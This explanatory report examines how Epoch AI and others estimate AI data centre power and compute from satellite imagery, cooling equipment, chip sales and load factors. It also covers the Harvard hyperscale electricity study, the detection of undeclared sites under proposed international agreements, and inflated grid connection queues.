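Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and other parts in its server. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and parts of the network. Epoch AI considers estimates based on chip counts more trustworthy than the cooling model, but can rarely make them because companies seldom disclose those counts.

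Usually the researchers work in the other direction, from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers the two overheads multiply to 1.74. Each building at Abilene has about 50,400 Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia rates at up to 1,200 W in these servers, so the building's IT power should be

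50,400 × 1,200 W × 1.74 ≈ 105 MW

This is within 2% of the 103 MW that Epoch AI now lists.

| Default | Value | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE, hyperscalers | 1.2 | The site is about as efficient as other large cloud companies' sites |
| Peak PUE, other operators | 1.4 | The site is close to the average for large data centres |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | Equipment outside the AI servers takes the same share of power for every type of chip |
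| Server and IT overhead together, for chips not made by Nvidia | 1.74 | Google's and Amazon's servers have the same overheads as a GB200 NVL72 |
| Delay between sale and use | One quarter | Owners install chips soon after buying them |

The value of 1.74 is probably the least reliable of these for Google's and Amazon's sites, because it comes from a competitor's server. If the true figure for Google's TPUs were 1.5, a Google site would hold 16% more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

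The type of chip, which Epoch AI usually has to infer, matters far more. All the buildings at Omaha have the same estimated IT power, but their estimated compute differs greatly.

| Building at Google Omaha | Opening date | IT power | Compute added, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
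| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 has 2.8 times the compute of Building 1 with the same power, entirely because it assumes Building 3 has newer TPUs. If Google has replaced the chips in Building 1 since it opened, the estimate in the first row is far too low. Satellite images would not show the replacement unless Google also changed the cooling equipment.

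The assumed chip mix can greatly affect an estimate of a site's compute, as Epoch AI's revision for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, shows. *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced an assumed 100,700 Ascend 910C chips with a mixture of four types, including Nvidia's H20. The site's estimated compute fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated power fell by only 1%. A change to the chip mix at Huawei's Horinger site on the same day was much smaller.

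Images occasionally help identify chips. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that the later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers, each drawing a little more power. This fits Nvidia's B300, whose sales were rising at the time.

This step carries some risk of circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips come partly from its data centre estimates. Its figures for xAI rest on its analysis of xAI's sites, and its figures for Amazon rest partly on Amazon's sites. Epoch AI says it infers a site's chips using only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data centre estimates.

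### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the facility power of each building at Abilene, near the bottom of its six values, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The midpoint of that range is about 165 MW.

Later evidence supports a low figure. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI reads this as IT power because Crusoe, which built the site, had already reported 103 MW of IT power per building. In October Epoch AI cut its projection for the whole site from 843 to 824 MW, or from about 105 to 103 MW per building. Its database now lists facility power of 144 MW per building. If that is right, the highest of the six values was about 32% too high.

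Oracle's statement confirms only the IT power. The 144 MW facility power is the IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4, which nobody has checked against a meter. If the true peak PUE were 1.3, the facility power would be 134 MW, below the figures from all six sources. Crusoe and Oracle also probably drew on the same design documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate measurements would be.

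The six values also measure different quantities. A substation shows how much power the site could receive, gas turbines show how much it could generate, and cooling units show how much heat it could remove. Companies size each with a different margin, so some of the spread reflects real differences rather than errors in reading the evidence.

### What the accuracy figures can show

The model's cooling capacity estimates were almost exactly right in two checks, one of them at Omaha. Epoch AI also compared the model with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and its predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. A prediction of 100 MW would therefore correspond to a reference value between 85 and 130 MW. That range is narrower than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects to cover 80% of its IT power figures.

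The range of 77% to 118% is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears. According to a footnote in the methodology, the largest error was originally higher, and the researchers tuned the model using the reference data along with theoretical considerations. A model nearly always fits the cases used to tune it better than it fits new ones, especially when it was tuned on only a few. The range shows that one set of formulas can describe these sites reasonably well, but not how far off the model will be at the next site.

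Some of the reference values are themselves estimates. IT power calculated from a chip count depends on the 1.14 overhead, so if that overhead is too low, the reference value will be too low, and a cooling model tuned to match it would have the same error. Reference values also exist only for sites whose owners or regulators disclosed something, and these may differ from sites with little or no disclosure, where the model matters most.

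Misidentifying a site's cooling type can produce errors well outside the published range. The mistaken estimate for Fairwater was about three times the building's facility power, or four times its IT power, and no adjustment to the tower formula would have fixed it. The main question for a new site is often whether the analyst has identified the cooling type correctly, and the published percentages do not help answer it.

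Product specifications suggest a wider margin of error. A cooling unit's capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice, but it has been able to check only a few sites.

The factor of 1.4 seems the best of these figures for a single site, because it is wider than the errors that remained after tuning. One site in five should still fall outside it. A factor of two would be more prudent for sites whose cooling type is uncertain or whose design is new to the researchers.

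Epoch AI's range has been wider in some cases. According to a Federation of American Scientists guide, Epoch's calculations for Colossus in Memphis gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW. The guide treats this as agreement, but a range that wide would include almost any plausible size.

### A public guide and a private model

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about satellite images than Epoch AI. In its guide, it recommends them mainly for tracking construction and considers them poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following activity at finished ones. An image can show that a building has a roof or that a company has installed 35 turbines, but power use is harder to estimate because nobody can see how fast the fans are turning. The guide responds to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that chip counts, chip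 types and power use are difficult to extract from images. They still seem to be right about chips, but the results at Omaha and Abilene suggest that they were somewhat too pessimistic about power use at large sites with visible cooling.

The guide estimates the capacity of a third substation at xAI's Colossus site by comparing it with another one there, which Memphis's utility had listed at 150 MW. The two looked about the same size, so the guide infers that the third also had about 150 MW. The utility later gave the same figure for xAI's extra supply. The comparison worked because both substations were built for the same customer at about the same time. Applying the figure to a substation elsewhere would be riskier.

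SemiAnalysis uses similar evidence on a far larger scale. It advertises that its *Datacenter Industry Model* estimates IT power for more than 5,000 sites from 2017 to 2032, and another version of its page gives more than 6,000. Its analysts use property records, permits and satellite images, with software that detects changes between images. They also request utilities' power data under freedom of information laws, which, unlike images, could provide a direct check. The model also assigns the megawatts in individual buildings to users such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

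SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to cloud companies, chip makers and investors as a spreadsheet with quarterly updates. The model's public description gives no error figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether covering 5,000 sites makes the estimate for each one less accurate. The firm also reconciles its site estimates with chip shipments. This can reveal missing sites, but it means that agreement between its site and chip totals is not independent evidence for either.

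Epoch AI covers fewer than 2% as many sites as SemiAnalysis, but it publishes its formulas, calculations and corrections. Anyone can see that it halved its estimate of Abilene's operating capacity in April 2026, and why. A SemiAnalysis customer may get a better estimate for a given site, but a government will find Epoch AI's estimate easier to defend in public.

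## Foreign, small and hidden sites, 2026

Epoch AI developed its satellite method on large American campuses, where it could compare its cooling model with figures from permits, utilities and companies that disclosed them. Far fewer such figures were available for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images, a few public documents and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

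### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and one of its buildings has no visible cooling equipment. That is probably too little cooling for buildings full of AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model put their IT power at 286 MW.

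Epoch AI compared the cooling estimate with the campus's electrical equipment. The substation gave an estimate of 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka, a Spanish technology site. The cooling estimate is 6% below the first figure and 24% above the second, which is reasonable agreement if all three describe IT power. If 304 MW is instead the substation's total capacity, some of it must power the cooling, and at a peak PUE of 1.4 only 217 MW would be left for computers.

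Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. One image showed vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. At an Alibaba site in northern China, a December image showed snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were off, since warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow.

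The fourth building showed no signs of operation. A local government notice recorded its completion around 23 September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database page for the site, therefore dates the building's opening to 22 December.

The same page lists only 170 MW of IT power for the three working buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens, well short of 286 MW. The difference is an allowance for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus:

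286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This correction is sensible, but it applies a district-wide average to one company's AI buildings. If Huawei had filled its racks, the three buildings would be using about 224 MW and the compute estimate would rise by nearly a third.

Epoch AI then inferred the chips from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C provides around 0.76 H100e (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence), so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the estimated 81,000 H100e. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

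Cottier and Bye checked this against chip supply. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have taken about 11% of them. That share seems plausible for one of the company's main sites, but it cannot confirm the chip count, because Epoch AI also used the sales estimates to decide which chips to assign to the buildings.

The published interval is wider than uncertainty in power alone would make it. Epoch AI puts 80% of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which becomes a factor of about 1.54 for 90% of them if proportional errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Applying that factor to 81,000 H100e gives a range of 53,000 to 125,000. The published interval extends especially far below this range, which would fit a site with older chips or emptier racks than Epoch AI assumed.

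Even at the top of the interval, Horinger is small beside the largest American site. Cottier and Bye estimated that it has 7% of the compute of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which makes Colossus 2 the largest site by power as well as compute and lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

Horinger's ranking within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's at Wuhu. But Epoch AI had cut its estimate for Wuhu to 53,000 H100e, well below Horinger's, six days before their article appeared.

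### How much depends on the assumed chip

Horinger has about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. If Horinger's 170 MW had the same mix of chips as Omaha, it would have about 143,000 H100e, more than the top of its published interval. Nobody has seen the chips at either site, so the comparison depends on whether Epoch AI assigned the right chips to each.

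Other sites in the database show how much this assumption can change a result. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes the site with snow in its fans, which has almost exactly the same power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* covers a site near Omaha that has the same power as the Omaha site.

| Site | IT power | Assumed chips | Compute, H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 189 |
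| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 476 |
| Google Papillion | 237 MW | TPU v4 to v5p | 101,000 | 426 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | TPU v5e to v7 | 199,000 | 840 |

Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei has 40% of Horinger's compute because it assumes that Alibaba filled Zhangbei with H20s. At 0.15 H100e each, that takes roughly 210,000 H20s, or one in seven of those sold to China. If Alibaba put some of them elsewhere and used Huawei chips at Zhangbei, the estimate for the site could double without any change in its electrical power.

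Google's Building 2 at Omaha and Building 1 at Council Bluffs, Iowa, each have 79 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI dates both openings to 19 November 2024. Yet Epoch AI gives the Omaha building 48,000 H100e, while its *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives the other 68,000, or 42% more. Epoch AI updated the Council Bluffs page a month before the Omaha page, so it may have changed its assumptions about Google's chips in between. If so, a ranking of the two sites by compute would partly reflect when each page was updated.

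New buildings do not always raise compute per megawatt either. The next one at Horinger, due in early 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes these will be Huawei's Ascend 950DT and again multiplies the capacity by 76%. The building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, about 274 per megawatt, because Epoch AI counts each new chip as roughly half an H100e.

### Sites that are hard to see or attribute

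The cooling model needs cooling equipment that a satellite can see. Amazon's standard data centre has none that is obvious from above, so Epoch AI considers it outside the model's scope, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Analysts must rely on generator permits or company statements for these sites. Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard design to become less viable as chips run hotter. Other operators' sites can pose a similar problem, because water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

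Small data centres can also be hard to identify, because they may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and lack the distinctive features of large ones. The federation's guide therefore deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, but it uses a lower size threshold outside the United States so that its map is less weighted towards American sites.

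Researchers often have no permits to read for sites outside the United States. This limits forecasts more than estimates of what exists now, because an image can show equipment on a roof but not a building that nobody has started. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings under an unconfirmed second phase. Epoch AI's projection includes only one building beyond the existing four, because it was the only new one under construction in August 2026. If the report is right, the projection to 2028 could still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to Huawei's plans.

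Researchers who know a site's size may not know who uses its computing power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus of VNET, a data centre operator, has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but labels both claims "speculative". It gives the same label to Google DeepMind as the user of Omaha, although the owner of the chips there is clear.

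Not knowing a site's tenant can also make the compute estimate wrong, because analysts infer the chips partly from who bought them. Epoch AI assumes that the VNET campus runs on Ascend 910Cs. If the tenant had installed H20s instead, the site would have about 42,000 H100e at Zhangbei's ratio, a third of the listed figure. Mistakes about ownership leave the world total unchanged only when analysts know the chips by other means.

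### How much of the world's compute the map covers

Epoch AI calculates its map's coverage by dividing one estimate by another:

coverage = compute at the mapped sites ÷ AI compute deployed worldwide

The lower figure comes from its chip sales database. The method therefore measures what the map is missing without finding any of it.

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
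| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 96 | 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) |

Epoch AI's rounded totals from November 2025, 2.5 million H100e out of 15 million, give nearly 17%, so even the starting point is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports the 44% figure for September. The rise since then is tiny compared with the interval, but the two estimates probably share most of their errors, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either level.

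Coverage has to be recalculated constantly because companies keep buying chips, so a map with no new sites would cover a smaller share of compute every month. Tripling coverage in ten months therefore meant adding sites much faster than the industry added compute.

Adding more sites would not fix the problems that make the interval wide. A wrong assumption about Google's chips would shift the estimates for every Google site in the same direction, and errors in the sales estimates shift the whole denominator. Chips that have been sold but do not yet have a building would also make coverage look too low, unless the calculation allows for the delay. Epoch AI uses sales data to infer the chips at many sites, so the numerator and denominator are not independent.

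The missing share could consist of many small sites. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. If that is 46% of the world's compute and the unmapped sites get the same compute per megawatt, they have about 18 GW, enough for nearly 370 sites of 50 MW each. Across the interval for the 46% share, the number of sites would range from about 80 to 730. The older data centres that Epoch AI leaves out would need more power for the same compute.

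Coverage in one country can also be much lower than the world figure of 46%. The four Chinese sites named above, Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and VNET's, total about 289,000 H100e. That is 16% of the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria estimated were inside China at the end of 2025, and about 8% of the roughly 3.5 million implied by the Institute for Progress's later estimate. Any other Chinese sites on the map would raise these shares. On this evidence, adding up the mapped sites would be a very poor way to estimate China's compute, and dividing the sum by 46% would barely improve the estimate.

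### Could anyone find an undeclared site?

Some researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI development, which would depend on finding large undeclared data centres. The most common proposals for finding them use satellites and electricity data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals, of which six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring power consumption.

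One reason for optimism about detecting hidden data centres is that large sites have to release their heat outdoors. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the massive chillers this requires are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both visual and infrared satellite imagery as highly feasible within a year. It suggests that infrared images could reveal a working data centre because its chips run constantly, which may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day.

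Thermal cameras are also improving. In March 2026 SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite that can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful features of buildings. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when some known sites start operating.

Most of the optimists rely on more than one kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, records from suppliers of specialised equipment, and public sources such as news reports and social media. Inspectors would then need the images only for leads on where to look.

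Sceptics point out that heat and power use do not show whether a site is used for AI. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that images can find sites from scratch. Epoch AI's record is weak evidence about whether they can reveal unannounced sites, because most of its finds began with a public lead. For example, land clearing at Horinger started after an official ceremony, and VNET announced its project at Ulanqab.

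Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, make a more general argument for scepticism. An agreement would have to set a threshold for the amount of compute that inspectors must account for. They think that as the threshold falls, finding hidden capacity would become intractable first, while monitoring declared sites and tracking newly made chips would remain workable at low thresholds. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, there are many more buildings to check, and fewer employees and documents could reveal them. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

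That limit seems optimistic for today's searchers, given how much Epoch AI thinks it may be missing among sites below 100 MW. A government with its own satellites, inspectors and access to electricity records could do considerably better than a small research group, but no public test shows by how much.

A limit in megawatts also allows more compute as chips improve. At Horinger's ratio, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100e. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha in 2028, it would support about 51,000. Koopmanschap and Barten propose relying more on chip tracking. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search only for the chips that already existed when the agreement began. The ownership of existing chips is only partly known. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers had traced 15.7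 million to a specific company.

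## From lists of sites to electricity totals and planned demand, 2024 to 2026

Turning a list of data centres into an electricity total requires a capacity for each site and an assumption about how much of that capacity the sites use. The Harvard-led team that catalogued 403 US hyperscale data centres made this calculation and published its results in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026. The team's preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives enough detail to reproduce the total. The total depends less on the satellite images than on a data vendor's capacity figures and an assumed load factor.

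### From 675 records to 82 TWh

The team started with 675 hyperscale data centres listed by Baxtel, a company that sells data about the industry. Baxtel gave the power capacity of 397 and the floor area of 392. The researchers converted each address into a point on a rooftop and looked for a matching building outline in OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They then examined aerial photographs for large, uniform buildings with visible electrical equipment.

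This left 403 sites with a known floor area, and the team dropped the other 272. A site could lack a floor area because no building outline matched its address or because it was newer than the images, so the dropped sites probably include some of the most recent.

The photographs can confirm that a data centre stands at an address, but not how much power it can draw. For 397 of the 403 sites, the power figure comes from Baxtel, which compiled it from news reports, contact with operators and other sources. Under its agreement with Baxtel, the team cannot publish the site data, so outsiders can run the code only on synthetic examples.

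The average capacity is 39.9 MW, which the team treats as facility power. The total follows from three multiplications:

403 sites × 39.9 MW = 16,080 MW

16,080 MW × 8,760 hours = 140.9 TWh a year at full load

140.9 TWh × 0.58 = 81.7 TWh

The preprint gives 81.8 TWh because the team used unrounded capacities. That is about 1.8% of US electricity use.

### Choosing the load factor

Nobody outside the companies knows how hard these sites run, so the team calculated the total for four load factors.

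| Load factor | Assumption | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, at sites sized for the servers' rated power | 67.7 TWh |
| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, at sites sized for the highest power measured in use | 81.8 TWh |
| 0.663 | The average load on the servers also applies to the whole facility | 93.5 TWh |
| 0.70 | Many of the sites train AI models | 98.6 TWh |

The third value comes from LBNL's server figures. If a server runs at full power for 48.8% of the hours in a year and draws 34.2% of that power the rest of the time, its average is

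0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

The team thinks this is too high for a whole facility, because companies size the electrical equipment for the hottest days and leave room for growth. The two lower values come from a power model by Newkirk and colleagues that allows for these margins.

The team then checked its central value of 0.58 with a second formula:

facility load factor = server load factor × PUE ÷ R

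R is a multiplier for design margin and headroom, which the team set at 1.30 for illustration. With a server load factor of 0.59 and an average PUE of about 1.29 for the main grid regions, the check gives 0.59, almost exactly the central value. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the result depends on the inputs chosen. Combinations the team tried with a smaller R and a higher server load factor gave 0.64 to 0.71, while a larger R lowers the result. If facility capacity includes cooling, R has to cover the peak PUE as well as any spare capacity, and an R of 1.5 gives 0.51. Newkirk's model and the check also use the same LBNL server figures, so they are not independent.

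The range of 48% to 70% still seems reasonable. It includes the 50% average use of grid connections that Smith and colleagues at LBNL suggest, and it overlaps with Epoch AI's range of 60% to 80%. At 80%, the total would be 113 TWh.

The range does not cover a mistake about what Baxtel's capacities mean. Companies often quote IT power, and if Baxtel's figures were IT power, the sites would use more than the team estimates. With the team's own server load factor and PUE, the total would be

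140.9 TWh × 0.59 × 1.29 ≈ 107 TWh

which is above the highest of the four scenarios.

### Predicting capacity from floor area

Six of the 403 sites had a recorded floor area but no recorded capacity. The team predicted their capacities from floor area, climate and grid region using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The researchers tested the model by comparing its predictions with some known capacities they had hidden from it. They report R², the share of the variation in capacity that the model accounts for, where 1 would be a perfect score.

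| Sites held back for the test | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.81 | 8 MW |
| A random 15%, repeated many times | 0.49 | 10 MW |
| Whole grid regions | 0.67 | 12 MW |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 12 MW |
| Whole climate categories | 0.28 | 14 MW |

The second row shows that the first row's result came from a lucky draw. The team considers the last row the right guide for places unlike those in its data. An average error of 14 MW is about a third of a typical site's capacity.

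The errors have little effect on this study's total. If all six predictions were 14 MW too low, correcting them would add about 0.4 TWh, and leaving the six sites out lowers the total only from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh.

The method would be much riskier for a map with hundreds of unknown capacities. The middle half of the team's sites have between 1.1 and 2.1 kW of capacity per square metre, so a building of 20,000 square metres could plausibly have from 22 to 43 MW. AI buildings can have far more capacity per square metre, and a model fitted to older cloud buildings would underestimate them.

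### Why the total is not a formal lower bound

The preprint does not call 82 TWh a minimum, even though the team left out 272 sites. Missing sites make the total too low, but the assumed load factor could make it too high, and the team cannot show which effect is larger.

After publication the lead author, Gianluca Guidi, was less cautious. Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) quotes him saying the paper "is just providing a floor estimate". He is probably right about national hyperscale use. If the 272 missing sites all exist and are half the average size, they would add about a third to the total. The 82 TWh would then overstate national use only if the true load factor were below about 0.43.

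The team also compared its total with the IEA's figures, which imply that US hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024. The 403 sites would account for 56% to 82% of that amount, depending on the load factor. Scaling their 82 TWh up to all 675 sites gives 137 TWh, which suggests that the missing sites are smaller than average, that some are not real, or that the IEA's figure is too low.

### What changed from the 2024 preprint

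Much of the same team had tried a broader count two years earlier. In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues estimated that 2,132 data centres of all kinds used 193 TWh in a year.

| | 2024 preprint | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 2,132 of all types | 403 hyperscale |
| Period | September 2023 to August 2024 | May 2024 to April 2025 |
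| Average capacity | 13.75 MW | 39.9 MW |
| Capacities predicted by a model | 337 (16%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Load factor | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Electricity a year | 193 TWh | 68 to 99 TWh |

Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the narrower scope, so it does not show that data centres halved their electricity use. The load factor also matters, since at 0.58 the 2024 total would have been 149 TWh.

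Guidi and colleagues were reassured that their total was close to the IEA's estimate of 200 TWh for 2022. But their list covered only 78% of US data centres, so the match suggests that their total was too high for the sites listed. Dividing it by 78% to account for the missing sites gives 247 TWh at a load factor of 0.75 and 191 TWh at 0.58. The 191 TWh figure is much closer to LBNL's estimates for those years, even allowing for the likelihood that the missing sites were small.

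The Virginia figures also suggest that the 2024 preprint's estimate was too high. It put the electricity use of all data centres in the state at 52 TWh a year, or 38% of the roughly 138 TWh of annual sales implied by the shares Grist reports. A load factor of 0.58 lowers the share to 29%, close to Dominion Energy's 28%. This is only a rough check, because Dominion's figure is for 2025 and covers only its own sales.

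The emissions estimate changed far more than the electricity estimate between the 2026 preprint and the journal article. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* gives the published figure as 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 45 million in the preprint. The preprint found that the sites' electricity was 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, while the published study found that it was about 10% less carbon-intensive.

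The likely cause is a conversion factor. For PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, the preprint used an emission rate of 535 grams per kilowatt-hour and the published study used 325. Fossil fuels supply 60% of PJM's electricity, and 60% of 535 is 321, close to the published figure, so the preprint had probably applied the emission rate of fuel-burning plants to all of the region's electricity, including nuclear and renewable power. An error like this biases the estimate for every site in the same direction.

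### How the range became one number

In Harvard's press release, *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*, Brownstein wrote that the sites used between 68 and 99 TWh of electricity, depending on how hard they were running. Many news reports gave only the central figure of 82 TWh, including CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* and a Grist article that *Fortune* reprinted.

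Some news reports also changed the meaning of the estimates. The press release compared the upper estimate with the electricity use of states such as Michigan, where sales were 99 TWh in 2024. Connecticut Public wrote that the sites used "at least as much energy" as Michigan, treating the upper estimate as a minimum. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia's data centers use* reported that Virginia accounts for about a quarter of the electricity used by all US data centres, but that share applies only to the 403 sites in the study.

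Some news reports also got units or magnitudes wrong. A Tom's Hardware headline gave the sites' electricity use as 82 "terawatts", and ITPro's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* kept the range but also printed it in terawatts. An annual total of 82 TWh is an average of only 9.4 GW. CBS News put the sites' emissions at 26 tonnes instead of 26 million.

New Atlas' *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states* gives the range and explains the assumptions, so a short news article can include both.

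### Requests for power that may never be used

Estimates of future demand have a larger problem, because many planned sites will never be built. Planners know of proposed sites mostly through connection requests, in which a developer asks a utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power at a certain place. Pending requests form the connection queue.

In Texas, requests from data centres and other large users to connect to the grid rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW, according to Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand*. The record demand on the Texas grid is 85.5 GW. Earlier in 2026, when these requests totalled 233 GW, only about 7.5 GW had connected and developers had not submitted the required studies for about 128 GW, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*.

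Official forecasts include these requests. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published a preliminary forecast of 368 GW of peak demand in 2032, more than 250 GW of it from large projects. Without those projects, the forecast would be at most 118 GW. Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT says its forecasts are wrong because data centres are asking for connections too early.

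Queues overstate demand partly because developers file duplicate applications. They apply in several utility territories and plan to build wherever power comes first, as the energy economist Severin Borenstein explains in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). A developer who wants one 1 GW site and applies in five places adds 5 GW to the queues. Adding up several utilities' queues makes the overstatement worse, because each utility may see only one of the five applications.

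Other requests come from speculators who have no tenant and sometimes no land. They hope to sell a site with a place in the queue to a company that needs one. In Texas, they only had to fill in an information form to join the queue.

Some planned demand disappears when developers have to commit money to it. AEP Ohio's pipeline of data centre projects shrank by more than half after the state adopted rules that included study fees of up to $100,000, according to Reuters. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago and the Mid-Atlantic, cut its tally of high-probability demand by about 40%, to 11 GW, after it began requiring more collateral. A developer with a tenant and financing would be unlikely to abandon a large project over a $100,000 fee, so most of the withdrawn requests in Ohio were probably speculative, though some developers may have moved real projects to other states.

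Exelon expects only 22% of a 65 GW pipeline to materialise by 2040, according to a data centre company executive's commentary in the trade magazine POWER. Nobody knows whether that ratio applies to Texas, but if it did, 104 GW of the state's queue would still materialise, more than its record peak demand.

National totals have all these problems, and they also combine figures that utilities compile differently. Reuters counted more than 700 GW of requests across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, over ten times industry estimates of what US data centres now use. But some utilities report only projects with signed contracts, while others include casual inquiries, so the sum has no clear meaning.

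Company announcements overstate demand in a similar way, and usually give optimistic dates. In late 2026 CBS News reported about 2,000 US facilities planned or under development. Connecticut Public cites a market tracker that found 578 under construction. The two counts may use different definitions, but together they suggest that most announced sites are still only plans. Projects that do get built can also open late, as those at Abilene and Ajman did.

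### Comparing forecasts with chip supply

A data centre needs chips as well as electricity, so researchers can test utilities' forecasts against the number of chips that manufacturers can make. For example, 90 GW of new facility power would run about 36 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 and 2.1 kW of IT power per GPU. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by late 2025. The comparison is rough, because many data centres do work other than AI and later chips will use more power each.

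The 90 GW is the growth in data centre demand that US utilities and regional planners expect by 2030. The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts they submitted to the federal energy regulator. Market analysts expect no more than about 65 GW, so Grid Strategies concludes that the forecasts overstate either the size or the speed of the growth by about 40%. Grid Strategies slides published by NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, show two benchmarks, of about 60 and 65 GW, one of them based on chip shipments.

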